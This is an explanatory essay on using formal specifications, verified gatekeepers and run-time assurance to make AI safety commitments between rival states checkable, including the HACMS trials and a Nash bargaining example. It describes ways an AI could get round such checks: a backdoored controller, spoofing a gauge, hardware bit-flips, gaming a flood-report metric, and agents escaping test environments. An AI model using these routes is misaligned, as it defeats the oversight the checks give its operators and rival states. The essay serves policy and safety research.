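Two states that accept the same model of the tank can still disagree about which water levels are acceptable. Suppose an overflow would cross the border into the rival's fields. The town that owns the tank wants to store as much water as it can, while the rival would like a limit well below 7 metres. More measurements won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree on how the water behaves.

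### From a sentence to a formula

Everyone can agree that the tank must not overflow or run dry, but a checker needs something like

$$\Pr\left[\,3 \le x_t \le 7 \ \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,T\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

To get this far, the rivals have to choose a formal language, here a logic for statements about probability and time. They have to choose a time horizon $T$ and the thresholds, which are 3, 7 and the permitted risk $\delta$. They also have to replace each ordinary word, such as "overflow", with a predicate, a condition that is either true or false in every state of the world model.

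The tank certificate allowed no risk and had no end date. Once a specification allows some risk, the total risk depends heavily on the time horizon. If the chance of an overflow is one in a million each hour, it is about 0.9 per cent over a year and 35 per cent over fifty years. A short horizon is also easy to exploit, since a controller that holds the level for exactly a year and then empties the tank meets a one-year specification.

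Dalrymple and colleagues add that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely. An AI told to make the town as safe as possible always has a reason to do more, unlike a controller that only has to keep the water in range.

The main difficulty is defining the specification's predicates, such as "harmful". A rule against harmful advice from a chatbot again requires modelling the chatbot's readers. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

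A specification can sometimes replace a difficult word with a simple measurement. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, gives Dalrymple's example that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing, even if you don't understand music. This works because quiet sound is enough for safety. Many other measurements only tend to go along with safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI optimising for such a measurement can meet it without being safe. For example, an AI told to keep the number of reported floods low might suppress the reports instead of preventing floods.

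### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 is no specification. At Level 1, a pool of human judges evaluates the system, and at Level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Rivals would argue about who picks the judges or who trains the AI.

Level 3 consists of hand-written formal specifications for limited properties, like the one for the tank. At Level 4, the specification is still a logical formula at the top level, but neural networks define the human concepts in it. The formula might be "nobody is ever injured", with a trained network used to classify what counts as an injury. A proof would then show only that this network never detects an injury, and whoever trained it could have deliberately made it miss some.

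At Level 5, AI writes the specification out of smaller parts and people audit every part. At Level 6, people write a comprehensive specification by hand, which takes enormous effort. A Level 7 specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Even two friendly governments seem unlikely to be able to negotiate one, and hostile governments seem less likely still.

Rivals should probably start at Level 3, where experts from both sides can read the whole text. Level 5 may become realistic for longer specifications if each state audits the parts with its own people and AI.

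### No launch without confirmation

Even a one-line rule can go wrong. Suppose a treaty forbids any AI system to launch a nuclear weapon without human confirmation, and the negotiators formalise this as

$$\text{launch}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{confirm}(s) \ \text{ for some } s \text{ with } t-600 \le s < t,$$

with time in seconds. Whenever the system sends a launch command, an officer must have pressed a button in the previous ten minutes.

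Suppose "launch" refers to commands on one channel, but the AI sends its commands on another. In the model, the condition before the arrow never occurs, so the rule is true whatever the button does, and would be true even if there were no button. Logicians say such a rule holds vacuously, and a checker would still accept the proof. The checking state can guard against this by asking for an example run in which a launch happens, and by confirming that the proof fails when the button is removed from the model.

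A system can also satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. If an officer presses the button every few minutes out of habit, every launch during the shift satisfies the rule, and one press covers a hundred missiles. The negotiators could fix this by requiring a separate confirmation for each order, naming the target. But the officer may still be looking at a radar picture that the AI got wrong, and no condition on buttons can show that the officer understood the situation or felt free to refuse.

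### Five candidates

The table lists five rules that a treaty might contain, roughly from the easiest to formalise to the hardest.

| Rule | What a formula can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA synthesiser refuses listed sequences | No product matches an entry on the list | Dangerous sequences that aren't on the list |
| Limits on outgoing network traffic | Bytes per second and permitted addresses | What the permitted messages do |
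| No nuclear launch without human confirmation | The order of recorded events | Whether a person really decided |
| No unauthorised access to computers | The login rules of a known machine | Who has authority over every other machine |
| No loss of human control | A timer or an off switch | Most of what people mean by control |

Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. Comparing an order with a list is simple, but the rule has to compare the proteins that the DNA encodes, because many DNA sequences produce the same protein. The genetic code has about three spellings for each amino acid on average, so a protein of 100 amino acids has about $3^{100}$, or $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible DNA sequences. Comparing proteins is still easy to formalise, but it gets much harder if the rule should also catch altered proteins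 that do the same damage. For a broader rule that rejects anything usable for making pathogens or toxins, Dalrymple and colleagues need a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

A limit on outgoing traffic can be specified with hardly any model of the world. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, copying it out at 1,000 bytes per second would take almost 32 years. But a stolen password or an order to attack would get through the same limit in a fraction of a second. To stop secrets leaking, a specification could require that the outgoing messages be the same whatever the secret is. This is a condition on pairs of runs, known as a hyperproperty. Dalrymple and colleagues include hyperproperties among the conditions a specification can express.

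Another example is a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A state can prove this about its own computers, and would want to with or without a treaty. But its rival wants proof that the state's AI won't break into computers elsewhere. That requires a worldwide record of who may use which machine. Even with such a record, an AI that logs in with a stolen password looks like an authorised user.

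The available formulas for human control describe substitutes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a set time or has a remote kill switch. Kolly and Segerie describe another of Dalrymple's ideas, a reward that turns negative after a deadline, which gives a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. A rule that the system does nothing after midnight unless a person renews its permission is easy to formalise. But an AI can do a lot of damage before midnight, and meeting any set of specifications may not amount to control.

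### Orders from a minister

Each government would want exemptions for its armed forces and spies. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists the military advantages at stake for the United States and China, including better intelligence, targeting and command. Neither is likely to give these up. Suppose the two sides agree that their AI systems won't break into each other's computers unless a minister orders it:

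$$\text{intrusion}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{order}(t).$$

A proof that a state's software never carries out an intrusion without orders doesn't protect the rival from a deliberate attack, because the same state controls the orders. The proof does rule out, within the model, an intrusion that nobody ordered. This is useful because neither government wants its own software to start a conflict by accident.

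Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has proposed something close to this. She argues that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Without such a rule, an attacked country might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the strike or lost control of a machine.

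Any specification that rivals accept will probably forbid only harm that no one ordered, because harming one side is often what the other side wants. For example, a missile-defence AI that works perfectly makes its owner safer and weakens the enemy's deterrent. A specification could limit harm by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, as in Ammann's thesis. But if harm to the rival counted, every successful act of espionage would break the limit, and if it didn't count, the rival would have no reason to care about the proof.

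### Gaps and secret lists

If both sides can read a specification, they can also see what it leaves out. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose proposals appeared alongside Sisson's, wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. If a treaty listed only those three sectors, a state could build an AI that attacks waterworks and still prove that it had complied.

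Lists of military systems pose a harder problem. To prove that its AI never touches the rival's nuclear command network, a state has to know which addresses belong to that network, and the rival won't want to reveal them. Simply hashing the list wouldn't hide it, just as hashing didn't hide the tank controller's gain, because IPv4, the older but still common format for internet addresses, has only about 4.3 billion possible values to try. Better cryptography doesn't solve this, because a component that blocks forbidden addresses has to allow or refuse each address the AI tries, so its owner could discover the list by trying them all.

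The states could instead list the addresses that the AI may contact and forbid the rest. This protects the rival's secrets, but the rival learns a good deal about what the AI is for.

### Two versions of one promise

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

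An engineer could reasonably turn Bessent's version into a rule that a person must approve every major military action before it happens. Xinhua's version suggests a rule that a person must be able to stop the system at any moment. Neither rule implies the other. A missile that an officer approves but nobody can recall satisfies only the first. If a swarm of drones picks its own targets while an officer watches with a working off switch, it satisfies only the second.

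The English and Chinese texts of a treaty could differ in the same way as these accounts, though the accounts are not translations of a single text. Jiang worries that the two countries could interpret even matching words differently, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

Formal language could help. Each side would write a formula from its own version of the treaty, and a program would search for a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to become useful for finding such cases. The search would find cases like the missile and the drone swarm, which negotiators would much rather discover while drafting the treaty than during a crisis. If the search covers every situation in the model and finds no difference, the two formulas are equivalent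 within that model, even if translators disagree about the prose.

### Eliciting wishes and solving for a bargain

Before he joined ARIA, Dalrymple sketched a procedure for agreeing on specifications. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote under his online name, davidad, proposes a system to help representatives decide which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called elicitors would then help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate, which is a good way to catch rules that a system can meet in letter only. A bargaining solver would calculate how much each party gains from each possible policy for the AI and choose one. The parties would review the choice and vote on it before anyone deployed the system.

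The draft dates from 2022, and Dalrymple has since marked it largely outdated. Kolly and Segerie objected that the draft replaces a technical problem with a political one. Someone has to decide who the parties are (countries, companies, religions, future generations), who speaks for them, how much weight each gets, and how to measure what each gains or loses. Between two rival states, the first three questions are easier, since there are two governments and each has a veto. Measuring gains and losses is harder, because both governments have reasons to lie.

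The programme that Ammann now directs took up these ideas in October 2024, when it offered £3.4 million for research on how Safeguarded AI should fit into society. It asked for ways to let people deliberate over specifications and acceptable risks, and for "quantitative bargaining solutions" where their goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. It also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which engineers use for nuclear power and aviation. Such a curve might permit an accident that kills at least 10 people once a century, and one that kills at least 1,000 people once every 10,000 years. Rivals drawing up a shared curve would have to decide whether to give foreign deaths the same weight as their own.

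Ammann's programme has funded six teams for this work, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy. The funding call mostly concerns public consultation about particular uses of AI in areas such as energy or transport, so its methods would need a lot of adapting for governments trying to outwit each other.

### A bargain over two risk thresholds

Suppose states A and B are negotiating two limits that would bind them both. The cyber limit caps the yearly probability that a state's AI attacks foreign computers without an order. The pathogen limit caps the yearly probability that a state's AI gives an outsider a usable recipe for a pathogen. Both limits start at 1 in 100, and the negotiators can make each up to 100 times stricter. Let $u$ be the number of tenfold cuts in the cyber limit and $v$ the number in the pathogen limit, each between 0 and 2.

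A mainly fears cyberattacks, and it sells AI services around the world, so a strict pathogen limit would cost it some business. B mainly fears pathogens, and it has a large cyber force that a strict cyber limit would slow down. Compared with having no agreement, they gain

$$G_A = 4u - v, \qquad G_B = 5v - 4u.$$

The states would never agree on either limit alone, because each limit benefits one of them at the other's expense. A package can benefit both. The standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the package with the largest product $G_A \cdot G_B$. Here it sets $v = 2$, since strict pathogen rules cost A little and help B a lot. The product is then

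$$(4u - 2)(10 - 4u),$$

which is largest at $u = 1.5$, where each state gains 4. The pathogen limit becomes 1 in 10,000 a year and the cyber limit about 1 in 3,200. It doesn't matter what units the states use for their gains. If B doubled all its numbers, every product would double and the same package would win.

But B can do better by lying. If it exaggerates the harm to its cyber force and reports $5v - 6u$, the method gives $u \approx 1.08$, which loosens the cyber limit to about 1 in 1,200. B's true gain rises from 4 to about 5.7, and A's falls to about 2.3. A state can also improve its share by making sure that having no agreement would hurt it less, for instance by building more cyberweapons before the talks. Ammann wants bargaining methods that work when the parties' preferences are only partly known, which would help with honest uncertainty but not necessarily with deception.

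The arithmetic seems more useful for finding trades than for deciding how to divide the gains. The two probabilities are also meaningful only relative to a shared world model.

### Red lines that exist in words

The overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may be the most promising place to start. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that it may offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field, although New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

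The United States and China have already agreed on one relevant principle. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

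Negotiators could formalise part of this sentence as the button rule, with a separate confirmation for each order. That would cover the launch command but not "the decision", which leaders may make after reading a summary and analysis that were both produced by AI. The button rule would still exclude a launch that no human ordered, which both governments presumably want to prevent anyway.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader and harder to write as a formula. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's summary that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. They could define "major" with a list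 of weapon types or a threshold for expected deaths. A list would be easier to check, because expected deaths depend on a forecast.

Leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on five red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its designers about its ability to cross the other four lines.

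The ban on copying is the closest to a specification. A rule that no weights leave a data centre without a signed approval combines a traffic limit with a confirmation, both of which are easy to state. "Improve" is vaguer, since an engineer may approve hundreds of AI-written changes to a training program without studying any of them. For weapons, negotiators could begin with incomplete lists of forbidden sequences and chemicals. They could define "serious losses" from a cyberattack as a sum of money, but a proof would then need a model that predicts the damage. Nobody has a usable formula for undue power or for misleading a designer, and a rule against deception has the same problem as the rule about a chatbot's beliefs.

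Washington and Beijing could try out the method on the 2024 sentence without revealing secrets. Each could write a formula for human control over a fictional launch system, and a program could then check for cases where the formulas differ. This would take a few weeks and need no access to either side's AI. If they couldn't reconcile their formulas even for a fictional system, they would at least know that they had agreed to the wording without agreeing on what it requires.

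## Is it easier to certify a gatekeeper than the AI behind it?

After two states agree on a specification, one of them still has to prove that its AI meets it, and nobody can do that for a large model. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking each action the AI proposes, without examining the AI itself. For the tank, the gatekeeper would be a few lines of ordinary software between the AI and the pump, and the rival could read all of them.

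### Checking actions instead of the AI

In each cycle, the AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper uses the world model to work out every possible result. If all of them meet the safety specification, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper blocks it and a simple, trusted backup controller acts instead. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this check as a core feature of guaranteed-safe AI, in which no output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it.

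Suppose the tank's level is $x$ and the AI proposes to add an amount $u$. The gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if

$$|x + u - 5| \le 1.$$

If the proposal fails, the backup sets $u = 5 - x$, which aims for exactly 5 metres. The tank's equation is still $x' = x + u + d$ with a disturbance $d$ of at most 1 metre, so

$$|x' - 5| \le |x + u - 5| + |d| \le 1 + 1 = 2,$$

and the water stays between 3 and 7 metres.

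This proof holds for any source of $u$, whether the two-neuron network, a model with a trillion parameters, or a dice roll. If a backdoored AI encounters its trigger at 6.5 metres and proposes to add 5 metres of water, the gatekeeper calculates $6.5 + 5 - 5 = 6.5$ and blocks the proposal, and the backup removes 1.5 metres.

The check is also much easier than verifying a network. A network verifier has to cover every water level and every response the network might give. The gatekeeper checks one proposal at one water level at a time, so it needs only a little arithmetic.

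The gatekeeper works only if the pump is strong enough. At 7 metres, the backup removes 2 metres in one step, twice as much as the original controller ever did. A pump that moves only 1 metre per step would still be enough if the backup ran it at full power, because $7 - 1 = 6$ passes the test. If the pump could move only half a metre per step, no gatekeeper could help, because a long storm can add a metre at every step.

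### Simplex, run-time assurance and shields

Engineers have used this design for decades. Lui Sha developed a version called the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster, more complicated one. A small verified component allows the fast program only to reorder the list, not to change, add or delete items, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

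Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the old one can handle.

Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the system did not require any proof about how he would behave.

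In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the gatekeeper is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. The shield can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the learner and replace only its unsafe actions. To build either kind, a program treats safety as a game against the environment and works out the states from which the system can always avoid losing. The program needs only a coarse model of the environment, as long as the model allows for everything the environment might do. The amount of computation depends on that model and the specification, and doesn't increase with the complexity of the learner.

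Shielding research still often uses toy worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a tool on small grids where an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava or escape a pursuer. The tool generates the world model automatically, and the user never has to look at it. It can do this because the grid is a program with known rules. Nobody can generate a model of a waterworks this way, and a rival would insist on reading the model anyway.

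### Why a gatekeeper would appeal to rivals

Since the proof holds for every possible AI, the certificate doesn't need to mention the AI's weights. The proving state could publish the gatekeeper's source code and proof while keeping the AI secret, without zero-knowledge cryptography. The checking state could compile the code itself, or even write the gatekeeper, as the distrustful party writes the safety policy in Necula's scheme.

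Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. A state could therefore replace its AI every week under the same certificate, and its rival wouldn't learn that a new model existed.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, already protects itself from strangers' software in this way. Hobbs and colleagues explain that anyone can send it code over the internet to run on its robots. Checking all this code in advance would take the staff far too long, so a safety filter adjusts any command that would make the robots collide, changing as little as possible.

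The Robotarium owns its robots and the filter, but a rival's gatekeeper sits in the rival's building, so a checking state would need attestation or inspectors to confirm that the published gatekeeper is running and that the pump takes commands only from it. That is still a smaller job than identifying the model on thousands of AI chips, because the inspectors can concentrate on one simple device and the wires around it.

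Publishing the gatekeeper also reveals the world model in its code, which a state may want to hide. A military gatekeeper would be especially revealing, because an enemy who reads the rules confining a drone to a certain area learns where the drone can't attack.

### What engineers have proved about software

The tank's test fits on one line, but it runs on a computer with other programs, any of which might overwrite it. Sha therefore lists three properties to verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for.

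Software proofs can cover much of this. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control over the machine. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that seL4's developers proved that the code does what its specification requires and that seL4 can keep programs in separate compartments that don't interfere with each other. The table gives the size and cost of seL4 and three other verified systems, as of 2017.

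| System | Purpose | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Core of an operating system | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| certiKOS | Lets several operating systems share a computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt | Checks that code from the web stays in its sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |
| CompCert | Translates C programs into machine code | 42,000 including proof | | 3 |

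Designing and writing seL4's code took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11. The team spent another nine person-years improving its tools. The verified kernel was only about 10 per cent slower at passing messages between programs than an unverified competitor.

RockSalt is the closest of these systems to a gatekeeper, because it checks untrusted code before the browser runs it. A gatekeeper for a large industrial plant would be bigger. At seL4's rate, 5,000 lines of code would need about 240,000 lines of proof and five or six years of one expert's time. A company might find this too expensive, but a government that wanted an agreement could easily pay for it.

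### The HACMS trials

The American military research agency DARPA tested verified software in its HACMS programme by giving professional hackers six weeks and full access to the source code and design documents. At the start, the hackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in mid-flight and crashed its operator's computer. Fisher and colleagues describe how engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software over three phases and applied the same methods to a Boeing helicopter that could fly with or without pilots.

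After the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the hackers couldn't break in remotely. In the second phase, the engineers ran seL4 on one of the onboard computers, put unverified camera software in one compartment and gave the hackers administrator rights there. The hackers destroyed the camera software during a flight, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

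The third phase added a kind of gatekeeper, a verified monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter out of a permitted area. The engineers then simulated sabotage by a maintenance worker who installed malware and by a supplier who delivered an infected camera. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

The monitor withstood the attack even though part of the aircraft's software was hostile and the hackers had full knowledge of the code. This is encouraging for rival states, because a state could publish a well-built gatekeeper without making it easy to defeat.

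But HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the hackers weren't allowed to touch it. A state that wants to cheat can tamper with every part of its own gatekeeper, including the hardware. The proofs also depend on other assumptions. When a research group tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, it found bugs even in the verified compiler CompCert. Some were in a part that the proof didn't cover, and others were in the model of the hardware. The developers have since fixed and verified the unproved part.

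### Proofs written by AI

Ammann says proof effort has historically grown too fast as systems got larger, and she expects AI to change this. So far, AI has reduced the work of writing software faster than the work of verifying it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Rebuilding a program is a different task from proving it correct, and she presents large-scale verification by AI as her programme's goal, not as something it has achieved.

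AI can already write proofs for smaller programs, such as Philipp's proof checkers, although errors can remain in places that the specification doesn't cover.

A gatekeeper is well suited to having an AI write its long proof. The specification is short enough for experts from both states to read, and neither state has to trust the AI that writes the proof. The benefit would be largest for a system like a power grid, where the code that predicts the effect of each command is much longer than the final test.

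AI also helps attackers. The hackers who tested HACMS were people with a deadline, and AI models have since found flaws in Lean that its developers had missed. A cleverer attacker can't make a proof false, but is better at finding an assumption behind it that doesn't hold.

### Does everything pass through the gatekeeper?

The tank proof depends on complete mediation, the condition that every effect of the AI on the world passes through the gatekeeper. This assumption is built into the equation, because $u$ is the only quantity in it that the AI controls.

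In a real waterworks, the AI's computer might share a network with the system that opens the drain valve. The AI might also be able to email an engineer and ask them to open it. If the AI can alter the reading from the water gauge, it doesn't need to get around the gatekeeper. Suppose the true level is 7 metres but the gauge shows 5. The gatekeeper will then allow the AI to add a metre, since $5 + 1 - 5 = 1$, and the water can rise to 9 metres.

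A verified kernel can close many such routes inside one computer, but the hardware may open others. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the machines' physical properties. For example, a program that reads one row of a memory chip often enough can flip bits in the next row, which it has no permission to change.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Such environments are mostly ordinary software and network settings, so the incidents don't refute any proof about a gatekeeper. But they are strong evidence that complete mediation can fail in practice, even at companies with expert staff and strong reasons to contain their agents. A checking state should therefore investigate any claim of complete mediation by having its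 own experts look for ways out.

The condition applies to only one installation. Because the weights are a file, the state can also run a copy of the same AI elsewhere with no gatekeeper, and no search of the building would reveal this. The tank would remain safe, because its proof never depended on which AI was running, but a rival that fears the AI rather than the tank would have learned very little.

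### Power grids, chatbots and coding agents

A gatekeeper can only check actions whose effects somebody can model. Power grids suit this fairly well because an AI that runs one issues a limited range of commands, such as raising a generator's output or opening a switch, and engineers have reliable equations for their effects. Suppose two identical lines carry 60 megawatts each and neither can safely carry more than 100. If the AI proposes to disconnect one, the gatekeeper calculates that the other would have to carry 120 megawatts and blocks the command.

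The equations must still describe the system after something breaks. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Suppose the tank's pump loses half its power without anyone noticing. At 7 metres, the AI proposes to remove 1 metre, and the gatekeeper approves. The pump removes only half a metre, a storm adds 1, and the water rises to 7.5. The backup would have kept the water in range, since it would still have removed 1 of its usual 2 metres, but it didn't run because the gatekeeper had approved the AI's proposal.

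Safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can state that the car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly in every image. This helps with the specification, but the gatekeeper still needs sensors to locate pedestrians.

A chatbot is at the other extreme because it affects the world through what its readers do. A gatekeeper could limit the length of a message or block certain phrases, but it couldn't check whether "open valve 4" is good advice without a model of the plant and of the person at the valve. Users can ask about any plant in the world, so the gatekeeper would need models that cover all of them.

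Coding agents fall in between. A gatekeeper can restrict which files an agent changes and which addresses it contacts, because both actions go through an operating system that can block them. It is much harder to predict what a program written by the agent will do later on other people's computers. The gatekeeper could require a proof with every program, as in proof-carrying code, but somebody would first have to specify what the program should do.

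In a few cases, the specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI translate old programs from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security faults. The old program serves as the specification, and the AI has to prove that its translation behaves the same way. They add a requirement that the new code be free of certain kinds of vulnerability, since an exact translation might reproduce the old program's mistakes. Most programming tasks have no old program to compare with.

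A gatekeeper works best for AI with a small set of actions. This limits its value to rival states, which worry most about general-purpose models that write text and code.

### Somewhere safe to fall back to

Blocking an action is only useful if the alternative is safe. The tank's backup can always aim for 5 metres. Hobbs and colleagues list similar fallbacks for vehicles: a car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Switching the AI off may be dangerous, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out for a moving self-driving car.

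The gatekeeper also has to act while the refuge is still within reach. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, this is 25 metres. If the car is 24 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already too late to prevent the crash. The gatekeeper must therefore block actions that look harmless at the moment, and the proof has to show that a safe way out exists after every action it allows.

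A weak backup limits what the AI may do. If the backup can handle only calm weather, the gatekeeper has to keep the AI out of storms, even if the AI could cope with them. Mehmood (2021) loosens this restriction by letting the backup, which belongs to the trusted base in the original Simplex design, be another unverified system, perhaps a second AI. The backup proposes a complete sequence of commands meant to bring the machine to safety, and the gatekeeper checks the sequence before relying on it. If a later check fails, the machine carries out the last sequence that passed. This design would suit a secretive state, which could hide the backup as well as the main AI.

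Some systems have no safe default action. A missile-defence AI that does nothing lets the missile land, and firing at the wrong object may start a war. A power grid can't just stop either, because a blackout is one of the harms the gatekeeper is supposed to prevent. Grid operators could fall back on their older software, as the Boeing 777 does, but they would have to keep that software and the people who understand it ready. Refusing to answer is normally safe for a chatbot, but a coding agent that stops halfway through reorganising a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started or had been allowed to finish.

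### Time to check

The F-16's rescue system had only a few seconds to act. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres while a gatekeeper takes half a second to do a calculation.

Engineers can calculate the tank's safe levels in advance, so the test takes almost no time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it may be impossible to calculate all the safe states of a more complicated system beforehand. The gatekeeper then simulates during operation how the backup would bring the system to safety, which is easier but becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs.

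A gatekeeper should treat a late answer as a refusal, like the timer in Sha's sorting example. An AI then gains nothing by submitting proposals too complicated to check in time, because the backup takes over. The system stays safe but becomes less useful, and its owner may start to blame the gatekeeper. In a contest between two AI systems that attack and defend computer networks, a delay of a few milliseconds might decide the outcome, so each side would be tempted to remove the check.

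### Will the owner leave it on?

The proof applies to the tank only while the gatekeeper is connected. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to turn the protection off as one of the design questions for run-time assurance. A pilot may have good reasons to turn it off, for instance if a sensor fails and the system keeps pulling the aircraft up. A state can have the same reasons, as well as others that its rival would object to.

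Even the tank's gatekeeper gives its owner a small motive to bypass it. If the forecast is dry, the town could safely fill the tank to 7 metres, but the gatekeeper limits the target to 6. For a military system, the motive would be strongest in a crisis, when the owner most wants to act quickly and freely and its rival most wants the restrictions to hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover fewer steps. The expiry date protects an owner who forgets to check the system, but it doesn't protect a rival, because the owner can bypass it as easily as they can bypass the gatekeeper.

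Requiring both governments' consent to disconnect the gatekeeper would solve the problem in theory, but no state is likely to give a rival a veto over its own power grid or air defences. States might more readily accept a sealed device at the pump that sends a signed message every minute while the gatekeeper is in control. If the messages stopped, the rival would know within a minute that it could no longer rely on the proof, but not whether someone had disconnected the gatekeeper deliberately or a cable had broken.

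## Do narrow proofs show that an AI is under control?

Suppose the signed messages keep arriving, so the rival knows that the gatekeeper is connected and that the water is staying between 3 and 7 metres. That is good evidence for one narrow property, but the rival's government mostly wants to know whether people can still direct, correct and stop the AI. The proving state will be tempted to offer many narrow certificates as evidence that they can.

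### The coverage premise

The argument from narrow proofs to control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI in use has the properties $P_1, \dots, P_n$.
2. If it has all of these properties, people can't lose control of it.
3. Therefore people won't lose control of it.

The argument is valid, and certificates can support the first premise. The second, the coverage premise, is that the list of properties has no gaps.

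Suppose the list for the tank has three properties: the water stays in range, the AI reaches the pump only through the gatekeeper, and its computer sends out at most 1,000 bytes per second. All three hold for ten years. During that time the AI also writes the maintenance plans, and the town lets its engineers go one by one because the AI does their work better. The town can still switch the AI off, but nobody is left who could then run the waterworks. The town has lost most of its control even though every certificate was correct. A fourth property, that two people must always be able to run the plant by hand, would close this gap but not others that the list leaves out.

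To prove the coverage premise, someone would first have to replace "people keep control" with a formula $C$, and then prove that $P_1, \dots, P_n$ together imply $C$ in the world model. The result would be a theorem, but it would show that people keep control only if $C$ means what they mean by control and the model contains every way in which they could lose it. Neither condition is a mathematical statement. If the model has no engineers in it, the proof is still valid, even if nobody considered them. It assumes that the modeller included every relevant effect, as Dalrymple and colleagues require.

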